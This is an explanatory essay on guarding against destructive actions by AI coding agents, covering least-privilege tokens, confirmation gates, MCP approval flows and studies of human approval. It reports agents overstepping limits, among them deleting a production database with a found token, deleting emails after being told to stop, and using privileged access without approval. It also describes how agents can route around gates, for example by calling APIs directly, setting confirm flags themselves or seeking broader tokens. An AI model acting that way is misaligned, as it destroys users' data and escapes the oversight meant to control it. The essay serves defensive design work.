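Jacobs, writing for the technology site TechSpot, criticises PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. This seems a little unfair, since by Crane's account the task was in staging and the agent reached production only through a token it had found. A fairer criticism is that PocketOS left the token in a file the agent could read, without knowing what the token allowed, and had no recent backup of its own. Jacobs also faults the platform for weak guardrails and the lack of an independent backup.

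These views are mostly compatible. PocketOS's handling of the token made the deletion possible, and Railway's design made it immediate and impossible for PocketOS to undo. But the mishandled token is a weak argument against confirmation gates, because a gate is most useful when an earlier precaution has already failed. Misplaced credentials are also extremely common. Qu and colleagues cite a count by the security company GitGuardian of 12.8 million passwords and keys that leaked on public GitHub pages in 2023. Railway could also fix its API once for all its customers, including any who mishandle a token in the future.

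### Better models

Models have become better at avoiding actions their users don't want, though not steadily. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but that a growing share of them concerned broken instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 0.83 on a test of avoiding overwriting the user's data, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88. In simulations of coding work at OpenAI, it was also more likely than its predecessor to take actions that a user would strongly object to. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible, and says the absolute rates remained low.

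GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, made deliberately difficult with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs and Astra in 0.0%. In simulated coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI warns that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

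The same tests also support asking first. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from a 2.9% rate of destructive actions to 0.0%, the same improvement as a new generation of training brought. But a model can fail to follow an instruction, so the policy gives weaker protection than a gate that holds the call.

People will probably also give more work to agents they trust more. In the illustration above, if a model halves the risk per task but the company gives it twice as many tasks, the overall risk is still 39%.

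Users also do not always get the best model. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a safety mechanism had automatically switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8, a lesser model, before the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one PocketOS used, also deleted a user's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup.

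### Confirmations and automation

The remaining objection, that confirmations break automation, is a serious one. If Railway had started requiring a person to confirm every deletion through its API, a script that clears out test volumes overnight would have failed or waited until someone confirmed. Railway instead kept accepting the calls and delayed the erasure, so existing scripts still work.

Too many confirmation prompts can also make people less safe. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had let the agent act without asking. The researchers attribute this largely to the number of prompts, an effect known as approval fatigue. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

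But this objection applies mainly to asking about everything. In OverEager-Bench, OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than the harnesses that asked less, which completed 69.9 to 73.5%. This may overstate OpenHands's completion rate, because the researchers left out its runs that timed out, and some of those could have been waiting for an answer. Most companies rarely delete a production volume, so answering a question each time would take them a few minutes a year. For routine deletions, such as the test volumes at three in the morning, someone can approve a narrow rule in advance, provided that the rule and the token behind it cover only test volumes.

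## Limiting what an agent's credentials can delete

A confirmation gate restrains an agent only if the agent can't bypass it. Even if Cursor had asked a person before every use of Railway's MCP tools, the PocketOS agent could still have deleted the volume by calling the API directly. Madden (2026) points out in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that no tool can stop a process that holds a database's credentials from opening its own connection and running whatever commands those credentials allow. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes software for managing databases. A company therefore has to limit the agent's credentials before it can rely on a gate.

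Least privilege limits what an agent's credentials can delete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines it as giving the running agent only the capabilities its current task requires, and only for as long as the task requires them. The limit holds whether the agent misread its instructions, guessed wrong or followed text that an attacker planted. Neither a warning in the prompt nor a person's approval of one deletion narrows the credential, so an agent that had a broad token still has it afterward.

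### Why a token for domains could delete a database

A provider can limit a token by operation (it may add a domain but not delete a volume), by resource (it works on one project but not another) or by environment (it works in staging but not in production). Railway's *Public API* describes four levels of access. In Railway, a workspace is a team's shared area and can hold many projects.

| Credential | What it reaches | Limit on operations |
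|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | None listed beyond the user's own rights |
| Workspace token | One workspace | None listed |
| Project token | One environment in one project | None listed |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Depends on the permissions the user approved |

OAuth is a login method in which the user approves an application's access on a consent screen and never handles a token. The user creates the other three in Railway's dashboard. PocketOS had an account token. Someone could create one by accident, because the menu option for it is "No workspace", which sounds like less access rather than more. In January 2026, three months before the deletion, Railway (2026) wrote that users who made tokens for outside services had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

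Crane wrote after the deletion that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's documentation contradicts this for environments and resources but supports it for operations, at least for the dashboard tokens. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed", which seems too generous to Railway. The domains that PocketOS's customers used presumably belonged to the production environment, so a project token for managing them would have had access to the environment that held the database. The documentation doesn't mention any way to let such a token change domains without also letting it delete volumes. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but possibly not this database.

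Other providers do separate operations. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* lists permissions by type of resource and action, and its *domain:delete* page describes deleting domains as a separate permission. A token with only domain permissions cannot delete a disk. However, DigitalOcean also offers a "Full Access" option that covers new operations as the company adds them, so an old token can gain the power to delete things that didn't exist when the token was created.

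PocketOS needed to add and remove domains, so even a token limited to those two operations would have let an agent remove every web address the company's customers used.

### Separate identities, expiry and temporary grants

Railway customers can get some control over which operations an agent performs by giving it its own account. According to Railway's *Feedback*, a workspace user with the Member role can create and configure services but can't delete services, volumes or projects. According to a reply in *API Token Read Only Access*, tokens should inherit the role of the user who creates them. If so, PocketOS could have invited a second user with the Member role and created the token from that account, and Railway would have refused the volumeDelete call. With a separate account, the provider's records can also show which changes came from the agent and which from an engineer.

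Railway's guidance for agents partly works against this separation. Railway tells agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job, but it also tells an agent working in a user's terminal to use Railway's command-line tool, which runs on the session created by the user's login. The agent then presumably has all the user's rights.

Short-lived tokens mainly protect against forgotten credentials. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, whereas the PocketOS token was long-lived. A one-hour token left in an unrelated file would almost certainly have expired by the time the agent found it. But a deletion takes seconds, so expiry doesn't stop an agent that has a valid token. An application can also obtain a refresh token, which Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* says lets it keep getting new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. An agent that can read the refresh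 token effectively has a long-lived credential.

Jarmak recommends making the agent's normal identity read-only and granting each write separately. In Jarmak's example, an agent investigating a failed release can read the logs, configuration and running version, but can't change them. If it concludes that the team should go back to the previous version, it submits a request that names the service, the target version and the expected effect. A person or a separate policy check authorises that one operation with a token that expires after the call. This suits infrastructure work, where an agent often has to read a lot before it changes anything.

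An agent with read-only access can still leak anything it can read, so the company also has to decide which data the agent may see. But hiding too much can cause mistakes. Jarmak cites one organisation's account of a year of using agents, in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information. An agent that could see which services used a volume would be more likely to recognise a production database, so broad read access works well with strict limits on writing.

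### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A broker is a separate program that holds the credential, accepts a short list of requests and carries out those it permits. PocketOS could have put its Railway token in a small program that offered the agent two requests, one to add a domain and one to remove it. The program would have had no code to delete a volume, even if the agent had asked. Jarmak suggests this kind of arrangement for platforms whose own scopes are too coarse. The broker has to run somewhere the agent can't read its files, or the agent could take the token and call the API directly.

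In July 2026 Prisma announced a forthcoming service of this kind, the Prisma Migration Runner. As Madden describes it, the service will change the structure of a customer's database on request, so neither the customer nor the agent will need permission to modify the database directly. It will also be able to test a change on a copy of the database and take a backup immediately before the real change. The agent will still hold a token for Prisma's API, so the protection will depend on what else that token permits.

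### The live database that Prisma wiped as a scratch copy

Environment separation keeps work in a test system from reaching production. A deletion on 28 July 2026 shows what can happen without it. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. In a Reddit post excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer wrote that the agent had wiped the entire database "within 10 mins" and that weaker models working on the same project had never done so.

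The agent was using Prisma to compare versions of the database's structure. Prisma did this by replaying the project's history of structural changes in a disposable copy called a shadow database. Madden explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value. The agent ran "prisma migrate diff" and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped all 22 live tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated set of changes.

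The Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026) gives the fullest account of the losses. Nearly 130 records describing software tools disappeared, along with users, reviews and other content. Two entire tables were lost because the outdated history didn't include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other places, but still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

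According to SecurityLab's headline, the model confused production with a test environment. That may be right, but the command shows only that the agent put the live address where a disposable one belonged. The command's name would have made the mistake hard to catch, since "diff" normally means a harmless comparison. Prisma had already added a check that detects popular coding agents and requires explicit confirmation before they run "migrate reset" (described in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*), but the July deletion went through a different command.

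Madden blames such losses on the tools rather than the agents, and says Prisma 8 plans changes without a shadow database. This removes one way of making the mistake, though Madden concedes that it doesn't restrain an agent that holds the database's credentials. If the developer had given the agent a test database and no credentials for the live one, the same command would have wiped only test data.

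PocketOS had a separate staging environment but still lost its production data because the token worked in both. Abdelwahab describes Railway's environments as a way to keep actions in one environment from affecting another, and says administrators can mark an environment as restricted, which hides its settings and logs from other members. Neither feature would block an administrator's account token. An agent working in staging needs permissions that differ by environment. Several Railway customers ask for such permissions in the *Feedback* thread, so that a developer could, for instance, delete services in development but not in production.

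### Predicting what a task needs

Least privilege requires someone to know in advance which permissions a task will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, notes that researchers proposed the principle in 1975, but companies settled for fixed permissions for each role because adjusting access for every task took too much time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program could read it and choose the permissions before the agent starts.

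Noyan tested this on 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only six examples, then compared the two on the other 100 tasks. RoBERTa-large granted at least one unneeded permission in 23% of the test tasks and withheld at least one needed permission in 21%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 42% and 11%.

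Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and precision (the share of granted permissions that are correct, averaged over the 15 permissions) should be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. If 21% of tasks lack a permission they need, an agent that gets 20 tasks a day will have about four that stall or need a person to grant more access.

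The classifier still removed far more access than roles did. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and compared each method with granting every task all 15 permissions. Department roles alone removed 27.9% of the weighted total, while roles and the classifier together removed 84.4%. But this measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Roles and the classifier together left 23% of the tasks without a permission they needed.

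These results provide little evidence about deletion, because all the tasks were legitimate and synthetic, and none of the permissions in the paper is a right to delete anything. One of them is the right to send web requests, which the PocketOS agent used to delete the volume. A classifier could correctly grant that permission for a harmless task and still leave the agent able to misuse any token it found. Noyan reaches a similar conclusion about reading databases and argues that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier.

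### How narrow tokens lead to broad ones

When a narrow token fails, the quickest fix is often a broader token. In the support thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 reported that Railway had refused a deletion and, in the same post, asked for tokens with restricted permissions. A Railway employee answered that the token was apparently an OAuth token, which would need an administrator-level scope to delete a service. The employee added that personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely" and linked to the page for creating one.

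Another customer, Weber, wanted to manage scheduled jobs and monitor deployments on one project. Weber's workspace tokens seemed not to work, and a reply recommended an account token, citing its access to all of Weber's workspaces as an advantage. The narrower tokens may have been fine, because Weber had tested them with a query for the user's personal details, which works only with an account token. The documentation's first example is a query of this kind. A third customer, kkeril, got a "Not Authorized" error from the same query and received similar advice.

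Three threads are too few to show how common this is, but each customer had an ordinary problem and received advice that would solve it. An error message that named both the missing permission and the narrowest token that includes it would probably prevent some of these upgrades. An agent that hits the same error has a similar incentive to look for a broader token, and may find one that its user created earlier to get past that error.

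### Listing what a running agent can destroy

Because tokens accumulate in this way, a company can't rely on its own description of what an agent may do. Jarmak proposes an audit of one running agent at a time:

1. List every destructive action the agent's process can take without a new human decision. Include indirect routes, such as a service that acts on the agent's behalf, a stored administrator token, or the power to create credentials or change access rules.
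2. For each action, record which identity carries it out, what it can affect, and what evidence shows that the system permits or refuses it.
3. Check whether any credential within the agent's reach can delete both the data and its backups.
4. Make one identity that can routinely write read-only, and create a narrow temporary grant for one specific operation.
5. Attempt a forbidden write with the normal identity, which the system should refuse. Then use the temporary grant for its intended operation, which should succeed, and for similar destructive operations, which should fail.

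At PocketOS, a list of the agent's official tools would have missed the token, but a search of the files the agent could read would probably have found it. The team would then have needed to test what the token permitted. The test should use a throwaway volume, because it will delete its target if the limit doesn't work.

The evidence for this procedure is thin. Jarmak acknowledges that no controlled comparison supports it, and the direct evidence consists of two practitioners' accounts, one of which appears to describe the PocketOS deletion. Still, each test gives a definite result for one configuration. Jarmak advises repeating the tests after any change to a role, scope or tool. A DigitalOcean token with full access would need retesting even if the customer had changed nothing, because it gains permissions whenever DigitalOcean adds an operation.

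## What counts as a confirmation

Some tasks do require an agent to delete things, so even a well-limited credential can leave it with operations that someone else should decide on. A confirmation gate holds such an operation until that decision arrives. Many steps that look like confirmations don't do this. A step is a confirmation gate only if it meets four conditions:

1. The decision comes from outside the agent that made the request.
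2. The decision concerns this exact operation, including its target.
3. The decision comes before the operation has any effect.
4. Without the decision, the operation does not run.

Under the first condition, a human, a separate program or another model can decide, regardless of how well each judges requests. The fourth condition matters most when something breaks, such as when the approver is asleep or the approval window won't open. A step *fails closed* if it then refuses the operation. It *fails open* if it lets the operation proceed, which means it works as a gate only while someone is there to answer.

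### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, asked an agent to suggest what to archive or delete from an email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. Yue's request ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

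The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a harness replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a shorter version so the model can continue. Yue believes compaction removed the instruction to wait. Screenshots show Yue writing "Do not do that" and then twice more ordering the agent to stop, while it kept running commands to trash old mail. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer to kill the programs.

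Expertise has little to do with this failure, though Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asks what hope there is for everyone else if a director of AI safety research has such trouble. The instruction met the first three conditions for as long as the agent followed it, but it never met the fourth, because the email tool would carry out a deletion whether or not Yue had agreed. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and may have missed one, so Yue's explanation may be incomplete, but the weakness is the same either way.

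Afterwards the agent told Yue it had saved a "hard rule" to get explicit approval before acting. That rule is another written instruction, which the model may or may not follow. A stronger safeguard would be to change the program that sends commands to the mail service so that it blocks any attempt to trash email until Yue presses a button the agent can't press.

Instructions to ask first are still worth giving, as OpenAI's tests showed, but they can't hold the bad requests that remain.

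### Labels, flags, typed names and dialogs

Several other safeguards resemble a gate, and some of them become one under the right circumstances:

| Step | Why it may not be a gate | When it is one |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask before deleting" in the prompt | The tool works whether or not the agent asks | Never by itself |
| Warning label on a tool | It holds nothing | When the harness stops labelled calls and asks |
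| A --force or confirm=true setting | The agent can set it | When only the approver can supply the value |
| Typing the resource's name | The agent can type it | When only a person can reach the form |
| Dialog in the harness | A person may have chosen "always allow" | When a person answers for each call and the agent has no other route |
| Question relayed from the server | The server may proceed if nobody answers | When the server refuses without an approval |

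A flag like --force makes some sense for a person at a keyboard, who has to stop and add it. For an agent, an error message that reads "set confirm=true to delete" is just an instruction for the next step. Some tools first return a preview and a code, and delete once the agent sends the code back. The preview may help the agent notice a mistake, but the agent still makes the decision itself. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling infrastructure agents, likewise does not accept "approved=true" from an agent as independent authorisation.

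Typing a name is a better check than setting a flag, because the requester has to identify the target. If Railway's API had required the name of the environment as well as the volume's ID, the PocketOS agent would have had to look up the name and might have noticed the word "production". It might equally have copied the name into the request and gone ahead with the deletion.

Yao and colleagues tested labels and flags by building a small server with a tool for deleting notes and asking agents to delete a note titled "old draft". One version of the server only labelled the tool as destructive, and a second required a confirmation flag. The coding agent opencode and four software development kits (SDKs, which developers use to build their own harnesses) deleted the note without asking anyone when the server used the label, and when the server required the flag, the model supplied it.

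A third version asked the user a question and refused to delete without an answer. None of the five harnesses deleted the note with this version. One showed the question, and the other four couldn't relay it, so the server refused. Two other coding agents, Crush and Codex CLI, showed their own dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling it prevented the deletion. Nothing went wrong in these runs because the user wanted the note gone, but the label and the flag would have let an unwanted deletion through just as easily.

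Dialogs in the harness are the most familiar kind of gate, and they can meet all four conditions. Choosing "Always allow" breaks the second condition because the user approves future operations that nobody has seen. A dialog also covers only the calls that pass through it, and a person can approve the exact operation without understanding it.

When a server asks for confirmation, the harness has to pass the request to the user. MCP calls this elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three replies. "Accept" means that the user agreed, "decline" that the user refused, and "cancel" that the user made no choice, for example because the window closed or a page failed to load. A server that fails closed deletes only after "accept". A server must not send the request unless the harness has declared that it can relay such requests, so it also needs a rule for harnesses that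 can't.

### How often MCP tools and harnesses ask

MCP does not specify whether the server or the harness must ask for confirmation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but it uses the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks a recommendation, not a requirement. Developers on each side can therefore reasonably assume that the other side asks. Yao and colleagues found that the makers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off the server's confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

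Their study measured both sides from source code. For the servers, they took 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry: the 200 most popular and 800 drawn at random from the other eligible ones. Two AI models independently labelled a sample of 366 tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classed 269 as destructive. Two people checked 60 of the tools and put 58 in the same confirmation category as the models.

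An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 82 to 95%) have no confirmation on the server. About 70% have nothing, and 20% have only a warning label. Another 8.9% have a confirmation that the model can complete by itself. Only 0.5% require a person's answer before they run.

Few tools ask the user for confirmation, and most of those that do can proceed without an answer. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools, in 19 of the 1,000 repositories, that ask the user by default before a destructive action. If the harness can't relay the question, 30 of these tools proceed anyway, 100 accept a flag from the model instead, and 38 refuse.

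The study also traced an ordinary MCP call through 41 popular open-source hosts (MCP's term for harnesses and the SDKs for building them) with their default settings. Seven ask the user for approval, one uses the tool's labels to decide, one uses a language model to decide, and 32 have no approval step. The 32 include all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 finished applications. One of the 32 is OpenHands, which did ask before continuing in the tests of overeager agents, but those tests may have used different settings or a different kind of call. In 39 of the 41 hosts, labelling a tool as destructive did not change whether anyone had to approve the call.

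Whether a person sees a deletion before it happens depends on both the server and the application. One server in the registry has a tool that drops a whole database. The tool requests confirmation from the user, but proceeds if the application can't relay the request. Two popular applications, Cline and LibreChat, by default neither relay such requests nor add their own, so the database would be dropped without the user being asked. Yao and colleagues paired each sampled destructive tool with each of the 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. That is only slightly below the 64% of applications with no approval step, because servers rarely enforce approval when the application doesn't.

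The 60.7% does not measure how often real deletions go unapproved. An obscure application counts as much as a popular one, users can change the defaults, and the AI used for labeling marked some reversible actions as destructive. Closed-source products seem to do better. Adding seven of them, including Cursor and Claude Code, lowers the share to 47.5%, which is possible only if the seven have an approval step or a refusal for nearly every tool. The researchers assessed these seven from their documentation, not their code.

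They also modelled what would happen if developers changed the defaults. The table gives the results for the 25 applications:

| Default | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Flagged but harmless tools for which the user gets a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
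| Every application asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool asks through the application and fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions would achieve little because few servers send any. Changing the applications' defaults would close most of the gap, but it would also produce many more prompts about harmless tools. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools wrongly labeled as safe. The true figure is probably larger, since it rose to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts when the researchers included tools their program had missed.

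The last row shows why server developers can't fail closed everywhere. Most applications don't relay questions, so most deletions would become impossible. The server would even refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the harness, because it can't see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains approval itself. This would avoid the duplicate question for harnesses that do obtain approval, but an agent that writes its own requests could make the same declaration.

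None of these defaults would have stopped the PocketOS agent, because it bypassed MCP. Only a gate in Railway's own API would have applied to its request.

### Tying an approval to one operation

A request can change between its approval and the operation. He and Yu give the example of an agent that has permission to take a test machine out of service, but presents that permission with a production database machine as the target. Two tasks might also use the same permission at once, or an agent that gets no reply might repeat an operation that has already happened.

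European payment law deals with a similar problem. When a customer approves an online payment, the bank's system generates a code. Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* requires that the customer be aware of the amount and the payee, that the code be specific to both, and that any change to either make the code invalid. A thief who intercepts the code for a €50 payment to a shop can't use it to send €5,000 somewhere else. (The directive behind this rule is due for replacement. The EU published the agreed text of its successor in April 2026, according to Dudkowiak's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026).)

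The rule also covers batch payments, which are a good model for bulk deletions. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code for a batch had to depend on every account in it, given that a file might contain thousands. The European Banking Authority answered in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that it must, and that adding, removing or altering a single account number must invalidate the code. Similarly, an approval to delete three volumes should become invalid if a fourth is added to the list.

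A payment is easier to approve than a deletion because a customer can learn most of what matters from the amount and the payee, while an engineer can learn almost nothing from a volume ID. An approval tied only to the ID would specify the exact volume but could still be a mistake. The approver therefore needs a readable list of what the operation will remove, and the approval has to cover that list.

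KedgeFlow is one of two recent designs for infrastructure agents that bind approvals in this way. The agent holds no credentials for the target systems. A trusted program issues a signed permission for one action on one target, and a separate gateway, which holds the credentials, checks the request against the permission and marks the permission as used. When He and Yu made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions, an average of 80 each, exactly one attempt per permission succeeded. The gateway also rejected altered requests. However, the test ran on one machine against a simulated target, and the gateway carried out a harmful action when the researchers deliberately gave it a lax policy. Binding ensures that the operation matches the approval, but it doesn't prevent harm from an operation that should not have been approved.

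The other design, from *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), also ties the approval to the evidence behind it. The approver signs the proposed operation together with a digest of the evidence, a short string computed from the text that in practice changes whenever the text does. Just before the operation runs, a broker checks that the live system still matches the evidence closely enough, and for high-consequence operations it fails closed. He and Yu argue that this prevents generic rubber-stamping. It does stop anyone from reusing an old approval, but an approver can still sign a specific request without reading it.

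Exact approvals are also easier to audit. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes that companies selling agents put down a deposit, which pays users when an agent breaks a promise such as not deleting anything without permission. To settle a claim, a verifier checks that the approval came before the action and covered that exact session, tool and set of inputs. This tests the second and third conditions, although it isn't a gate because it happens after the damage. The system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the harness recorded approvals and other security-relevant details as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. A company that wants to know later who approved a deletion should therefore record the approval as structured data rather than rely on a chat message.

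### A delete call in two steps

A provider can combine these ideas by splitting deletion into a request and a later execution. Applied to PocketOS, the process might look like this:

1. The agent asks Railway to delete the volume 3d2c42fb. Railway deletes nothing yet. It lists everything the deletion would remove or break, including the volume, the production environment it belongs to, the database that is running on it and each of its backups.
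2. Railway computes a digest of the request and the list. It stores the digest with the identity of the requester and an expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes away, and tells the agent that the request is waiting for approval.
3. Railway sends the list to a person at PocketOS through a channel the agent can't use, such as an app on the person's phone. If the person approves, Railway records the approval against that digest.
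4. The agent repeats the request. Railway draws up the list again and computes a new digest. If the digests differ or the time has run out, Railway refuses, and the agent has to start over.
5. Railway marks the approval as used and deletes the volume. Any further request that relies on the same approval fails.

Since July 2026, MCP has had a mechanism that suits this. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) lets a server respond to a call with a question and a block of data called requestState. The harness asks the user the question, then resends the original call with the user's answer and the same block. The block contains what the server needs to continue, so the server doesn't have to store anything between the two calls.

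This convenience creates a risk because the block passes through the requester, which could alter it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a server that asks "Delete 3 files?" and records its progress in the block as step 1, along with the file names. If the server doesn't protect the block, a malicious client can change it to step 2 and substitute a different file, and the server will continue as if the user had agreed. MCP therefore requires the server to protect the block against tampering whenever it affects permissions or what the server does. Servers usually do this by adding a code that can be computed only with the server's secret key. MCP also recommends including the requester's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the request, and rejecting the block if it has expired or if the identity or digest doesn't match.

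Those measures don't prevent a requester from using an approval twice while it is valid. To prevent that, the server has to keep its own record of used approvals, as in the fifth step. Deleting the same volume twice changes nothing, but if someone has created a new volume under the old name in the meantime, the second call would destroy it. KedgeFlow avoids this by giving a recreated resource a different identity from the original. It also treats the permission as used when a reply gets lost, so the agent has to find out what happened instead of trying again.

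The separate channel in the third step is hard to get right. An ordinary elicitation answer comes back through the harness, so the server can't verify that a person gave it. An agent that can write its own program could connect to the server directly and answer "accept" itself. MCP also lets a server send the user to a web page outside the harness, a mode intended for passwords, payments and other sensitive steps. In that mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so treating it as approval to delete would be a serious mistake. The page needs a login that the agent can't use, which is why opening it on a phone is safer than using a browser the agent can control.

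The provider must also choose what the digest covers. A production database changes every few seconds, so if the list included the time of the last write, the second digest would never match the first and every deletion would be blocked. The list should contain the facts that would change the approver's mind, such as which services use the volume and which backups will disappear. Something can still change between the recheck and the deletion, so the system that performs the deletion has to check the conditions and delete in one indivisible step.

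With this design, someone at PocketOS would have been shown the words "production" and "backups" before anything happened, though it is less certain that they would have read them.

### When there is nobody to ask

Release pipelines and nightly clean-up jobs run unattended. In such runs, some existing tools block calls that need approval, which can break the job, and others let everything through. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI without an interactive user, it refused to delete the note on all three versions of the server because nobody could approve the call. Crush approves calls automatically when no user is present.

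However, the approver doesn't have to be present when the job runs. An engineer can approve an exact list of deletions in the afternoon, and the job can carry them out at night if the list still matches. Or the job can file its request at night, finish its other work and leave the deletion for the morning. With MCP's new mechanism, the first call ends as soon as the server has sent its question, so the server doesn't have to hold a request open while the user thinks, as Körbächer notes. Both arrangements need an expiry longer than 15 minutes, which makes the recheck more important.

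A company might instead approve a narrow rule in advance for routine deletions. This doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody decides whether to delete the particular volume, but change management has long allowed pre-approved changes.

That leaves operations that are urgent, destructive and unattended. Suppose a disk is filling up at three in the morning and an agent wants to delete old logs. If the gate fails closed, the service may go down before anyone wakes up. A company could reasonably decide in advance to let that one operation fail open because it would rather lose the logs than have an outage. It is much harder to think of an emergency that requires deleting a production database within minutes. Even when a database is exposed to the public internet, blocking access solves the urgent part of the problem and leaves the data intact.

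An agent that is told only "not authorised" when refused can go looking for a broader token. It has less reason to do so if it is told that the request is waiting for a named person's approval and that it should continue with other work.

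## How well people and models judge approval requests

A confirmation gate that works as designed will still let a mistake through if the approver says yes. If Railway had held the agent's call and asked someone at PocketOS to confirm it, that person might have glanced at the volume ID, assumed the volume belonged to staging and approved the deletion. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people and language models approve requests they should refuse.

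### What people approved in a simulated day

In August 2026 Yan, who also tested the tool classifier discussed earlier, had 113 people supervise an AI assistant through a scripted day of travel and office chores. They lived in the United States and did not work in software. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

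Yan compared three permission designs:

- *Approve everything.* The participant allowed or denied each action.
- *Model filter.* A language model let through eight actions that it judged to fit the request and passed the other ten to the participant.
- *Standing rules.* Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

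| | Approve everything | Model filter | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approved the timesheet deletion when asked | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |

Standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. The gap between standing rules and the model filter was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did badly mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 29 of the 35 rules about deletion, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan can't explain why they approved more often than the other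 groups did. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that an assistant should never do such a thing, and in 24 of those cases the same participant later approved it. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The model filter sent participants all seven overreaching actions for approval, along with only three necessary ones. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, which they should have refused, so even a filter that catches every such action depends on the judgment of the person reviewing it.

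These figures are not an error rate for engineers, because the participants were non-experts in a simulation where nothing real could be lost, and they may have wanted some of the extra actions. For example, at least 84% of those asked in each group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. It is harder to excuse approving the permanent deletion of a record that nobody had asked the assistant to touch.

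Yan also recruited extra participants for only the standing-rules group after the randomised phase ended. This probably didn't create the result, since the gap among the original participants was slightly larger, at 25 points. A more important limit is that seven of the 18 requests were bad, a far higher share than in real use. Someone who sees a bad request every minute has a reason to stay alert, so the experiment may well overstate how well people review requests.

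### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify it as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action.

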